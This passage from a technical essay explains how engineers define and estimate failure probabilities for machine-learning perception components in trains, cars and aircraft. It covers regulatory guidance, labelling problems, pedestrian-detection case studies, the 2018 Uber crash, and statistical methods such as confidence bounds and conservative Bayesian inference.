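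Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) had earlier described what a learned component can do wrong in a different way. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* starts from the ways, called hazard contribution modes, in which a component's output can put the whole system into a hazardous state. Some are failures of the component, but others are outputs that meet its requirements and are still dangerous. A failure that cannot lead to a hazard does not count.

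The scheme compares an output with three separate limits: how close it must be to the true value to count as accurate, how much error the requirements allow, and how much error the system can take before it becomes unsafe. Suppose a car uses a network to estimate the distance to the edge of its lane. An estimate within 10 cm counts as accurate, and the requirements allow an error of 30 cm. On a narrow road, however, the car crosses the line if the network overestimates the distance by more than 8 cm. (The distances are invented.) Then:

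| Error in the estimated distance | Accurate? | Meets the requirements? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm too long | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 cm too long | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 cm too short | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 cm too long | No | Yes | No |
| 40 cm too long | No | No | No |

A failure probability based on the requirements would count only the last row, although three of the five errors are dangerous.

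Smith and colleagues also ask whether the component is behaving as its developers expected from validation, the tests they ran before release. Combined with the question of accuracy, this gives four modes:

| | Accurate but hazardous | Hazardous with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | A car correctly locates lane markings that no longer apply after roadworks, and follows them | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is |
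| Unexpected performance | A drone turns left to avoid another aircraft, as its training rewarded, where the rules of the air require a right turn | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The left-hand column is the most useful part of the scheme. Test scores count accurate outputs as correct, so the first car and the drone could both score 100% and still cause a collision. The drone was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The left turn did earn the most reward, but the training had not accounted enough for short-range head-on encounters.

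Developers can often prevent expected failure modes by adding the dangerous conditions to the training and test data, or by penalising dangerous outputs during training. For unexpected modes, Smith and colleagues rely more on measures that work during operation, such as a monitor that checks outputs against safety limits, a fallback that disconnects the component, or a second function of a different design.

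But the boundary depends on what the developers know. Once they add pedestrians in dark clothes to their tests, the same miss becomes expected. The scheme also gives no probabilities, so it cannot fill the gap in the fault tree. Smith and colleagues present it as a guide for finding hazards, to be used alongside failure modes and effects analysis. They do not claim that their list of causes and remedies is complete, and they leave interactions with other components for separate analysis.

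### Reliable components and unsafe systems

Those interactions are central to a wider objection that component reliability is the wrong basis for safety. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that safety is a property of the whole system and that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers intended. One example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief false signal from the landing legs as they unfolded. The sensors were not broken, but the software, following its instructions, treated the signal as touchdown and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the ground.

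The objection is at least as strong for AI. Nobody can write a full specification for a learned component, so there are more ways for it to behave correctly by its own measure and still cause harm where it is used. For example, a lower error rate would not help the car that follows old lane markings, because its network has located the markings correctly.

An unreliable component can still make a system unsafe. The train detector's 4% miss rate alone produces a hazard rate about 33,000 times the tolerable one. Studying the interactions may reveal other dangers or lead engineers to add a safeguard that catches the misses, but they then need to know how often the safeguard works. Engineers can therefore sometimes reject a design because one component fails too often, but they always need more than a component's low failure probability to approve one.

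Engineers can also add some harmful interactions to the fault tree, each with its own probability. For example, "the car follows markings that no longer apply" can be listed beside "the car fails to see the markings". Leveson's objection remains strongest for interactions that nobody has thought of, because engineers cannot add those to the tree.

### What the rules ask for

Most of the current and proposed rules concentrate on the development process. EASA's guidance goes furthest towards a number.

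| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it asks developers for |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance published in March 2024 | Both: a controlled learning process, and failure probabilities where the safety assessment is quantitative |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Process; EASA's summary mentions no failure probability |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 | Process |
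| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Process and a reasoned safety argument, with no common failure rate |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition; voting on the third edition closed in November 2026 | A number for random hardware failures, process for software |

Issue 2 of EASA's guidance describes one possible route from test results to a failure probability. Developers list the component's failure modes and choose performance measures that correspond to them. They then estimate how much worse the network will perform on new data than on the data used to build it, and add that margin to the measured error rate. For example, if a runway detector misses 1% of the runways in its training images, and the developers calculate that the figure could be up to half a percentage point higher on new images, they would use 1.5%. Next they work out how the surrounding software changes the figure, for instance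 by combining several images, and look for conditions in which errors are unusually common.

This last step matters because, as EASA warns, such error rates are averages. If one image in ten shows rain, an average error rate of 1.5% could mean 10% in rain and less than 0.6% otherwise. An aircraft that makes its whole approach in rain would then face the 10% rate.

EASA also limits where developers may use learned components. Aviation assigns assurance levels from A to E according to the worst effect of an error, and for now EASA will not accept learned components that contain items at level A or B. This rules out the functions whose failure could most directly kill people. EASA set this limit because there is little operating experience with the guidance, and because nobody has yet established how developers can show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

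Even level C is demanding, since it usually corresponds to failure conditions that are allowed to occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If the runway detector had to act once per flight hour and every miss led to such a condition, a miss rate of 1.5% would be 1,500 times too high. Developers would have to rely on other equipment to catch nearly all the misses, or use the detector only where a miss does little harm.

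After approval, developers have to record data from service, set target values and check whether their original assumptions still hold. EASA suggests updating the initial safety analysis with these data. Developers could then treat a failure probability estimated before release as a prediction and correct it as data come in.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and consulted on it until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or be absent.

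EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 as the first step from guidance to regulation. EASA's summary describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The relevant part of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.

The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as independent of any particular technology and aimed at challenges such as transparency and human oversight. EASA intended Issue 2 as a basis for formal rulemaking, so the request for failure probabilities may appear in the detailed rules.

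A second proposal will apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on the first proposal.

The industry standard that Pai's committee is writing is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with the committee's next meeting on 7 December. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

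According to Pai, ED-324 is meant to provide guidance on process assurance that aviation regulators could accept as a way to comply with their rules. The first version covers only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that ends before the system enters service, so it applies to the train's detector but not to the drone. The committee also aims to align the standard to some extent with EASA's Concept Paper. Developers might therefore follow ED-324 for the process and still have to give EASA a failure probability for the safety assessment.

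ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety standards for road vehicles to AI. It covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance, so it includes a missed pedestrian even when all the hardware is working, which the hardware target of ISO 26262 does not. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, check the quality and completeness of their data, and assemble evidence for an argument that the vehicle is safe. That evidence can include measured error rates, but ISO/PAS 8800 sets no equivalent of the 10 FIT hardware limit. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, reviews ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO/IEC 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that gives guidance but no binding requirements.

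The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly mentions AI. Its tables advise against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2 and above, but this refers to programs that use AI to correct faults, not to classifiers that detect obstacles. Under this edition, developers have to treat a classifier as ordinary software and choose from techniques intended mainly for code that people write. They can follow all the techniques recommended for SIL 3 without stating how many obstacles the classifier misses.

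## Deciding which outputs count as failures

To count a classifier's failures, testers must first decide which of its outputs are wrong. For a relay this is easy, because the data sheet states when the contacts should open and close. The 4% miss rate of the train's obstacle detector, however, depends on human labels and on the rule for comparing them with the network's output. Changing either could change the miss rate, even if the detector stayed the same.

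### Why nobody can write the rule

A programmer cannot turn the requirement "detect every pedestrian within 10 metres" into a rule about pixels. An image of 1,280 by 960 pixels contains more than 1.2 million of them. Thousands change when a pedestrian puts on a different coat or steps into the shade, but the classifier should still detect the pedestrian. A mannequin in a shop window can produce nearly the same pixels as a living person, and the classifier should not count it as a pedestrian.

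Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show that written conditions can only partly specify what counts as a pedestrian. An object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, connected in the usual way and standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it leaves out people in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a car. Being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is a necessary condition, but dogs and dustbins also meet it. A program would also have to find heads and legs in the image before it could apply the first condition, and nobody can write a rule for recognising a leg from pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

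Developers therefore specify correct outputs by example. A written condition such as the height limit applies to every possible image, while a training example gives the correct answer for only one. For all other images, developers rely on what the National Academies report describes as a form of smoothness. An input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels, but the training set doesn't guarantee this.

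Salay and Czarnecki argue that learning conflicts with ISO 26262. The standard assumes that developers can specify each safety requirement completely and check every design step against it, but developers turn to learning because they cannot write the specification. Without one, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly it recommends them, become unusable, even if people can understand how the program works. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose requiring developers to program any safety requirement they can specify completely and to use learning only for the rest.

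One example of a requirement that developers could program is "detect obstacles within 10 metres", using radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). This is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting things, because every pedestrian is an obstacle. But if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs to identify which one is a person.

The argument is convincing for pedestrians, but it does not hold for all learned components. Researchers have trained networks to imitate an aircraft collision avoidance table that already lists the right advice for each situation, because a network needs less memory than the table. A clear definition also does not guarantee a working program. An obstacle on a railway is easier to define than a pedestrian, and could be defined as any solid object above a certain size in the space the train needs. Yet Gleirscher and colleagues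 expected both conventional image processing and trained networks to miss at least 2% of obstacles.

Testers don't need a complete specification to estimate a failure rate. They have to judge only the outputs in their sample, and people can usually tell whether an image shows a pedestrian even if they can't explain how they know. The lack of a specification is therefore a bigger obstacle to proving a network correct than to estimating its failure rate.

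### Human labels and ambiguous images

Measuring errors against human labels works well as long as the labels are much more reliable than the network. Suppose that labellers get a fraction r of the images wrong, the network gets a fraction e wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. With only two possible answers, the network disagrees with the labels on a fraction

e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

of the images. For a perfect network, e is zero and the measured error rate is r. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a network that never errs still appears to fail once in 1,000 images. That is about 1,300 times the 7.7 misses in 10 million allowed for the train's classifier.

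Testers can have people recheck every image where the network and the label disagree. This removes most false failures, but it does not reveal the people or obstacles that both the labeller and the network overlooked. Suppose labellers overlook 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set. The network misses 400 of the 9,900 labelled pedestrians and 60 of the 100 unlabelled ones, who are mostly far away or in the dark. The measured miss rate is 4.0%, but the true rate is 4.6%.

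The difference is small at a failure rate of 4%, but not at the much lower rates required for a train. If labellers overlook one obstacle in 10,000 and the network misses half of those, the misses that go uncounted are alone about 65 times the failure rate allowed for the classifier. Testers can avoid this problem by placing the obstacles themselves or by generating the images in a simulator, which records the position of every object. They then have to show that the staged or simulated scenes resemble real ones.

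Some images don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. A few grey dots at the side of a dark road may be a person or a post. Suppose that 2% of the images in a test set are like this and that a person is present in 30% of them. A classifier that answers "no person" to all of these images is wrong on 0.6% of the whole test set, and one that answers "person" is wrong on 1.4%. If nothing else in the images distinguishes the two cases, training cannot reduce the overall error rate below 0.6%.

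This limit applies to misses and false alarms combined. The classifier that always answers "person" misses no one in the ambiguous images, but it makes the vehicle brake for many posts. Engineers can therefore still demand a very low miss rate on ambiguous images if they accept the false alarms or add a better sensor. The National Academies report recommends identifying the sources of this uncertainty, because developers can reduce some of it with better sensors or more careful labelling, although no camera can show what is behind a parked lorry.

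### Substitutes for a complete specification

If developers cannot specify the right answer for every image, they can write conditions that every right answer must meet. Salay and Czarnecki call this a partial specification. It may include a height limit, or a rule that a pedestrian behind the glass of a shop window does not count. It may also include invariants, which state that certain changes to the image should not change the answer. For example, a pedestrian remains a pedestrian when the image shifts one pixel to the right or when snow starts to fall.

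Such conditions apply to any number of images, and some need no labels. Developers can use them to generate test images, guide training or check outputs while the car is driving. But the easiest conditions to check are not the most useful for safety. If the network reports a pedestrian 3 metres tall, it has broken a necessary condition, and the error is a false alarm. To catch a miss, developers need a sufficient condition, such as the one about arms and legs, which raises the grounding problem. Salay and Czarnecki suggest jointed models of the body that software can match to an image, but developers have to train those partly from examples too.

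A network that never reports a pedestrian would satisfy the height limit and every invariant, so the number of violations is at best a lower limit on the number of failures.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases its requirements on human vision. If a change to an image does not affect what people recognise, it should not affect what the network recognises either. To find out how much change people tolerate, Hu and colleagues altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and brightness, and showed them to about 2,000 participants. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. The researchers scored the visible change from 0 (none) to almost 1 (severe) and looked for the point at which people's answers became significantly worse.

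For frost, that point was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a network must be at least as accurate on images with up to that much frost as on the original images. A related requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labels. The limits vary widely, with people tolerating changes in brightness up to 0.87 but random changes in colour only up to 0.48.

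With random noise added, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell by 0.45 percentage points (standard error 0.61). Hu and colleagues demand 95% confidence that accuracy has not fallen, so they conclude that ResNet50 does not satisfy the requirement. That rule is sensible for a safety test, but the result is weak evidence that noise harms the network, because the drop is smaller than its standard error.

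The human-based requirement covers much larger changes than most robustness tests, and it gives a reason for where the limit lies. But it only compares the network's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals, so an inaccurate network can pass. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a network passes after recognising one of three original images and a third of the altered ones. The limits also depend on the images used. For a collection of very small images, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Human vision is also not always good enough for safety. A driver may be unable to see a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, but that does not reduce the harm if a car hits them.

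Local robustness is a narrower substitute. A network f is locally robust at an image x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within a small distance ε of x

where the distance measures how much the pixel values differ. The definition needs no label for x′, and for some networks engineers can calculate whether it holds. It covers slight sensor noise and some deliberate tampering. A different coat or a bank of fog changes far too many pixels to count as a small change. According to the National Academies report, the methods for proving robustness handle only very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks.

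Robustness also does not imply correctness. If the detector overlooks a lorry on the track and still overlooks it after every small change to the image, it is perfectly robust at that image. Engineers who use robustness to estimate a failure rate therefore also need evidence that the original answer was right.

### A pedestrian crossing: from vehicle to classifier

Engineers also have to work out how good the classifier's answers must be for the vehicle to be safe. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from a requirement for a self-driving car on British roads in daylight: it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive three requirements for the network that finds people in the camera images:

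- At 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss anyone in more than one of five frames.
- It must place each person within 50 cm of their true position.

The 50 metres are meant to let the car stop comfortably from 60 km/h. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 km/h every second, so it stops in three seconds. In that time the car would cover 50 metres at a constant 60 km/h, but only 25 if it slows down evenly. The limit is still reasonable, because the other 25 metres give the system about a second and a half to confirm what it has seen and start braking.

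The one-in-five rule comes from the design of the rest of the system. The car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame, or a thirtieth of a second. Gauerhof and colleagues give no reason for the 50 cm limit beyond their judgment that it leaves a sufficient safety margin.

They also require each labelled box to contain the whole person and to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. If a labeller left out an outstretched arm, a detector could appear to meet the 50 cm limit while exceeding it.

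Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a network on a public collection of driving videos and checked it against the requirements. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, contained no fog, and mostly showed pedestrians much closer than 50 metres. The network's miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, was 29% for people more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These averages do not show whether the network missed anyone in more than one frame out of five. Gauerhof and colleagues lacked the software to test that rule and left it for future work.

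### SMIRK: reusing the thresholds

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapts these requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The table shows the main limits and the results of the final test with both networks.

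| Limit | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% of detections correct within 80 m | An example in AMLAS, a guide to safety arguments for machine learning | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | Earlier research | 3.2% |
| At most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m | Earlier research | 0.15 per 1,000 |
| No more than one miss in five frames, in 99% of sequences | The crossing detector | 97.7% of sequences |
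| Position within 50 cm | The crossing detector | Largest error 12.8 cm |

Borg and colleagues say they confirmed the 93% in feasibility and system tests. Such tests can show that SMIRK reaches the figure and brakes successfully in the simulator, but not that a car would be safe with 7% of detections wrong. The rate also depends on which images are counted. Because the 94.4% is a share of all test images within 80 metres, including those with no pedestrian to detect, a perfect detector would have reached only 96.3%. SMIRK found the pedestrian in 98% of the images that contained one.

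The one-in-five rule changed its meaning when Borg and colleagues reused it, because SMIRK processes 10 frames per second instead of 30, so five frames last half a second instead of a sixth of a second. The written requirement allows 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, but the table of results allows 3%. The measured figure was 2.3%, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Most of these misses came from the anomaly detector, which wrongly rejected images of real pedestrians. Without the detector, the figure was 0.13%.

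Borg and colleagues count a detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the labelled box is at least half of the total area they cover. In one image, the network drew a box around most of a visible pedestrian, but this ratio was only 0.3. The labelled box was much larger, probably because a single pixel of the person showed below the arm. This output counts as an error, even though braking would have been the right response if the person was in the car's path.

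The car can also hit someone when the classifier has made no mistake. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK recognised the person and started braking at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit two pedestrians who had started only 15 and 20 metres ahead of it. Counting collisions would record these as two failures.

Neither project starts from a tolerable hazard rate, so engineers cannot tell from the 7% limit or the one-in-five rule how often a car would hit someone, or compare these limits directly with the train's allowance.

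### One detector, three failure rates

A small invented test shows how much the definition of failure matters. Twenty people cross in front of a camera, and each appears in ten frames, so there are 200 labelled boxes. The detector's results are as follows:

- It finds 12 people in every frame, with well-fitting boxes.
- It finds 4 people in every frame, but in five frames each the box covers only the upper body and overlaps the label by less than half.
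- It fails to report 3 people in two frames each, the second and the eighth.
- It fails to report 1 person in six frames in a row.

If we count every labelled box without a well-fitting match as a failure, the detector has 20 + 6 + 6 = 32 failures. If we count each person it misses entirely in at least one frame, it has four. If we count only people it misses entirely in two or more frames within any run of five, it has one.

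| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate | Time between failures at two demands a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed box | 32 of 200 boxes | 16% | 75 hours, if misread as a rate per person |
| Any missed person | 4 of 20 people | 20% | 60 hours |
| Any person missed long enough to matter | 1 of 20 people | 5% | 240 hours |

Between the first two rows, the number of failures falls from 32 to 4, but the rate rises from 16% to 20% because the first rate is per box and the second is per person. The hazard calculation requires a probability per demand, which here means per person, so the 16% does not belong in it.

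Counting a failure whenever a person is missed in any frame is cautious, but it includes harmless gaps. A faster camera can raise the failure count even if the car becomes safer, because each person appears in more frames and can be missed in any of them. The third definition is closest to the hazard if its time limit is right. How long a gap can last before it leads to a collision depends on the car's speed, its brakes and its distance from the person. A box that covers only the upper body may be accurate enough for a car that brakes but not for one that steers around people.

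### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was supposed to watch the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 100 metres away from her. At 45 mph (72 km/h), it could have stopped in less than 50 metres once it began to brake, even within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

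The software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Whenever the class changed, it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path. It could predict that a newly recognised bicyclist in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it to leave such emergencies to the operator.

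The design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to investigators quoted in Fortune (2019). The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet (about 116 metres) away. According to the NTSB, the software might still have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The omission therefore made steady classification much more important.

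Whether the classifier failed depends on how failure is defined. It succeeded if it only had to notice an object. If it also had to name the object, "vehicle" was wrong, but labellers could disagree about "bicyclist" for a woman walking beside a bicycle. A test on single images would also have missed the effect of the changing labels, because each change erased information that the software needed to predict her path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

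Other projects deliberately leave out some categories of people. Gauerhof and colleagues keep their scenario concrete by assuming that people cross the road only at the crossing. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so they exclude someone who has fallen on the road. If testers choose their images according to such requirements, the people left out count as neither hits nor misses, and the measured miss rate does not reflect how badly the detector performs on them.

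## Estimating the error probability from test results

Even when testers agree on what counts as a miss, the number of misses they count depends on which obstacles the test happens to include. A detector that misses 2% of obstacles has a 13% chance of detecting all 100 obstacles in a test, so a test with no misses does not prove that the miss probability is low. Engineers need to know the highest miss probability compatible with the results.

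### Confidence bounds

Suppose that a detector misses each obstacle with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at most k misses in n tests is

P(at most k misses) = sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%. If the true miss probability were higher than the bound, a test would turn out this well less than 5% of the time.

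If there are no misses, only one term remains:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) gives the exact number of error-free tests for two common limits, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

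Every miss raises the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one miss, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten. For the detector that missed 40 of 1,000 obstacles, the bound is 5.2%.

The train's classifier may miss at most 7.7 obstacles in 10 million. To support that limit, it needs

3 ÷ (7.7 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 3.9 million

encounters without a miss. At two a day, one train would take some 5,350 years, and a fleet of 1,000 trains more than five years. If the classifier missed one obstacle along the way, the test would have to grow to about 6.2 million encounters.

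A classifier that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail this test. One with half the permitted miss probability would miss an average of 1.5 obstacles in 3.9 million, and would miss none only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier would need a miss probability of about 1/28 of the limit. Rejecting a bad classifier takes far fewer obstacles. One that misses 4% of obstacles has a 95% chance of missing at least one of the first 74, while a classifier that met the limit would miss one that early in only about one in 17,500 tests.

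The calculation also assumes that developers chose the classifier before they saw the test results. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, warns that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose that 20 networks each miss 4% of obstacles and that their results on 1,000 images vary independently. By chance, the best-scoring network will miss only about 28, which gives a bound of 3.8%, lower than the true rate. Developers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance that the bound is wrong by 20, but they then need twice as many error-free tests. The same division works for bounds on several conditions at once, as in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025).

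### Images from the same scene

Testers can collect thousands of images from a few minutes of video, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing. If the detector misses a lorry in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so counting both frames as independent tests overstates the evidence.

Patel and Jung measured how much treating frames as independent tests affects conclusions about networks that detect cars with lidar. They had the detector reject its most uncertain detections, then tested whether the share of wrong detections among the rest stayed below a limit when conditions such as distance or weather changed. When they counted every frame as an independent test, 168 of 240 results showed whether the detector met the limit, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded sequence once.

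nuScenes, one of the datasets used, has 6,019 validation frames, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If a detector made no errors on these frames and the frames were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the error probability per frame. Counting scenes instead gives an upper bound of 2% on the share of scenes with an error.

The truth is usually somewhere in between. If each scene contributes m frames and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, then n frames are worth about

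n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 40 frames per scene, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 6,019 frames to about 1,200. Patel and Jung leave the estimation of this dependence to future work and recommend counting sequences unless somebody has shown that the frames are independent. Even sequences can be too generous a count, because nuScenes scenes from one drive share the same vehicle, day and weather.

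Failures cluster in operation for a similar reason. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a program's inputs can drift into a region it handles badly and stay there for a while. When a train enters a bank of fog, its obstacle detector may miss several obstacles in a row, then none for months.

### Wrong labels

Because wrong labels can look like misses, they put a floor under the bound, however many images the testers collect. If 1 "obstacle" label in 1,000 really belongs to a clear track, a perfect detector gets these results:

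| Images labelled "obstacle" | Apparent misses | Bound with perfect labels | Bound with these labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.003% | 0.12% |
| 3.9 million | 3,900 | 0.000077% | 0.10% |

Rechecking the apparent misses removes this floor, but it does not reveal obstacles that both the labellers and the detector overlooked. If the detector misses half of the obstacles that the labellers overlook, the labellers can overlook at most about 1 obstacle in 6.5 million before these hidden misses exceed a tenth of the train's limit.

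Patel and Jung had the same problem with KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. At one threshold, 1,536 of the detections counted as wrong did not lie on any labelled object. Some may have been unlabelled cars, but Patel and Jung did not check how many.

### Bayesian estimates

A confidence bound uses only the test results. Bayesian estimation also uses what engineers believed beforehand, which they express as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

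pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

After k misses in n tests, the updated distribution is again a beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its mean is

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

The numbers a and b work roughly like misses and hits from earlier tests. With a = b = 1, all values of p are equally likely before testing. After 40 misses in 1,000 tests, the mean of p is 41 ÷ 1,002, or about 4.1%.

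The prior has little effect here, but it has a large effect when there are no misses. For the train's limit, the uniform prior requires almost exactly the 3.9 million encounters given by the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, is another common way to represent ignorance, and some regulatory guidance recommends it. It puts more weight on very small values of p and requires only 2.5 million encounters. Choosing between these two supposedly neutral priors therefore changes the required driving by more than 1,900 years for one train. A prior with a = 1 and b = 3.9 million would meet the limit without any testing.

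### Taking the worst prior

Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but they may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss probability is below this value". *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that starts from such partial beliefs. The method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits the stated belief and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

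Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to tests with failures and applied it to driverless cars. The engineer states a confidence θ that p is no higher than a goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit L. If the tests produce no failures, the worst prior has just two possible values. It puts probability θ on ε, the worst value that meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above L, where a system violates the requirement but is hardest to catch. After n error-free tests, the confidence that p is within the limit is at least

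θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

Suppose that the train's engineers aimed for a miss probability 100 times lower than the limit. The number of error-free encounters they need for 95% confidence depends on how strongly they already believe that they have succeeded:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Encounters needed | Years for one train |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 million | 9,200 |
| 50% | 3.9 million | 5,300 |
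| 90% | 0.98 million | 1,340 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, the car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality under the classical calculation. Under conservative Bayesian inference, it must drive 69 million fatality-free miles if engineers are already 90% confident that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are only 10% confident.

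The reduction in testing is justified only if there are good reasons for the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a car with a simple, conventionally programmed safety system that can stop it if the learned software fails. For a network alone, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how engineers might derive prior confidence from proofs of robustness, assuming that the verification tool is correct and that images close to each other have the same true label. Neither approach helps the train's engineers much, because they would have to be 90% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 130 million, when published results suggest that such classifiers miss at least 1 in 50.

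### Evidence from driverless cars

Cars in service can supply far more data than a test track, but developers keep changing the software. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven the necessary 69 million miles before its developers release a new version. If engineers are certain the new version is no worse, they need no more miles. If they are 99% confident, they need another 19 million, and if 80%, about 170 million.

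The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the strong belief about the safety goal applied only to the old version. Engineers who can justify the same belief for the new version would do better to start again. Developers who retrain a classifier every few months may never collect enough evidence about any one version.

Fatalities per mile also measure the whole car, so they give no failure probability for the classifier. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how developers could obtain one from operating logs. Its example is a monitor that checks the car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. Each decision counts as one test. If the monitor allows a movement, developers can usually see from what happened next whether that was right. If it makes the car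 brake, they have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The paper does not model errors in the developers' judgements.

They also ask how much it matters whether the log separates false positives from false negatives. As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference. In their example, the monitor then fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions:

| What the assessor knows | Further error-free decisions needed to restore 95% confidence |
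|---|---|
| One failure of unknown type | About 10¹⁰ |
| Its type, and that neither type is rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
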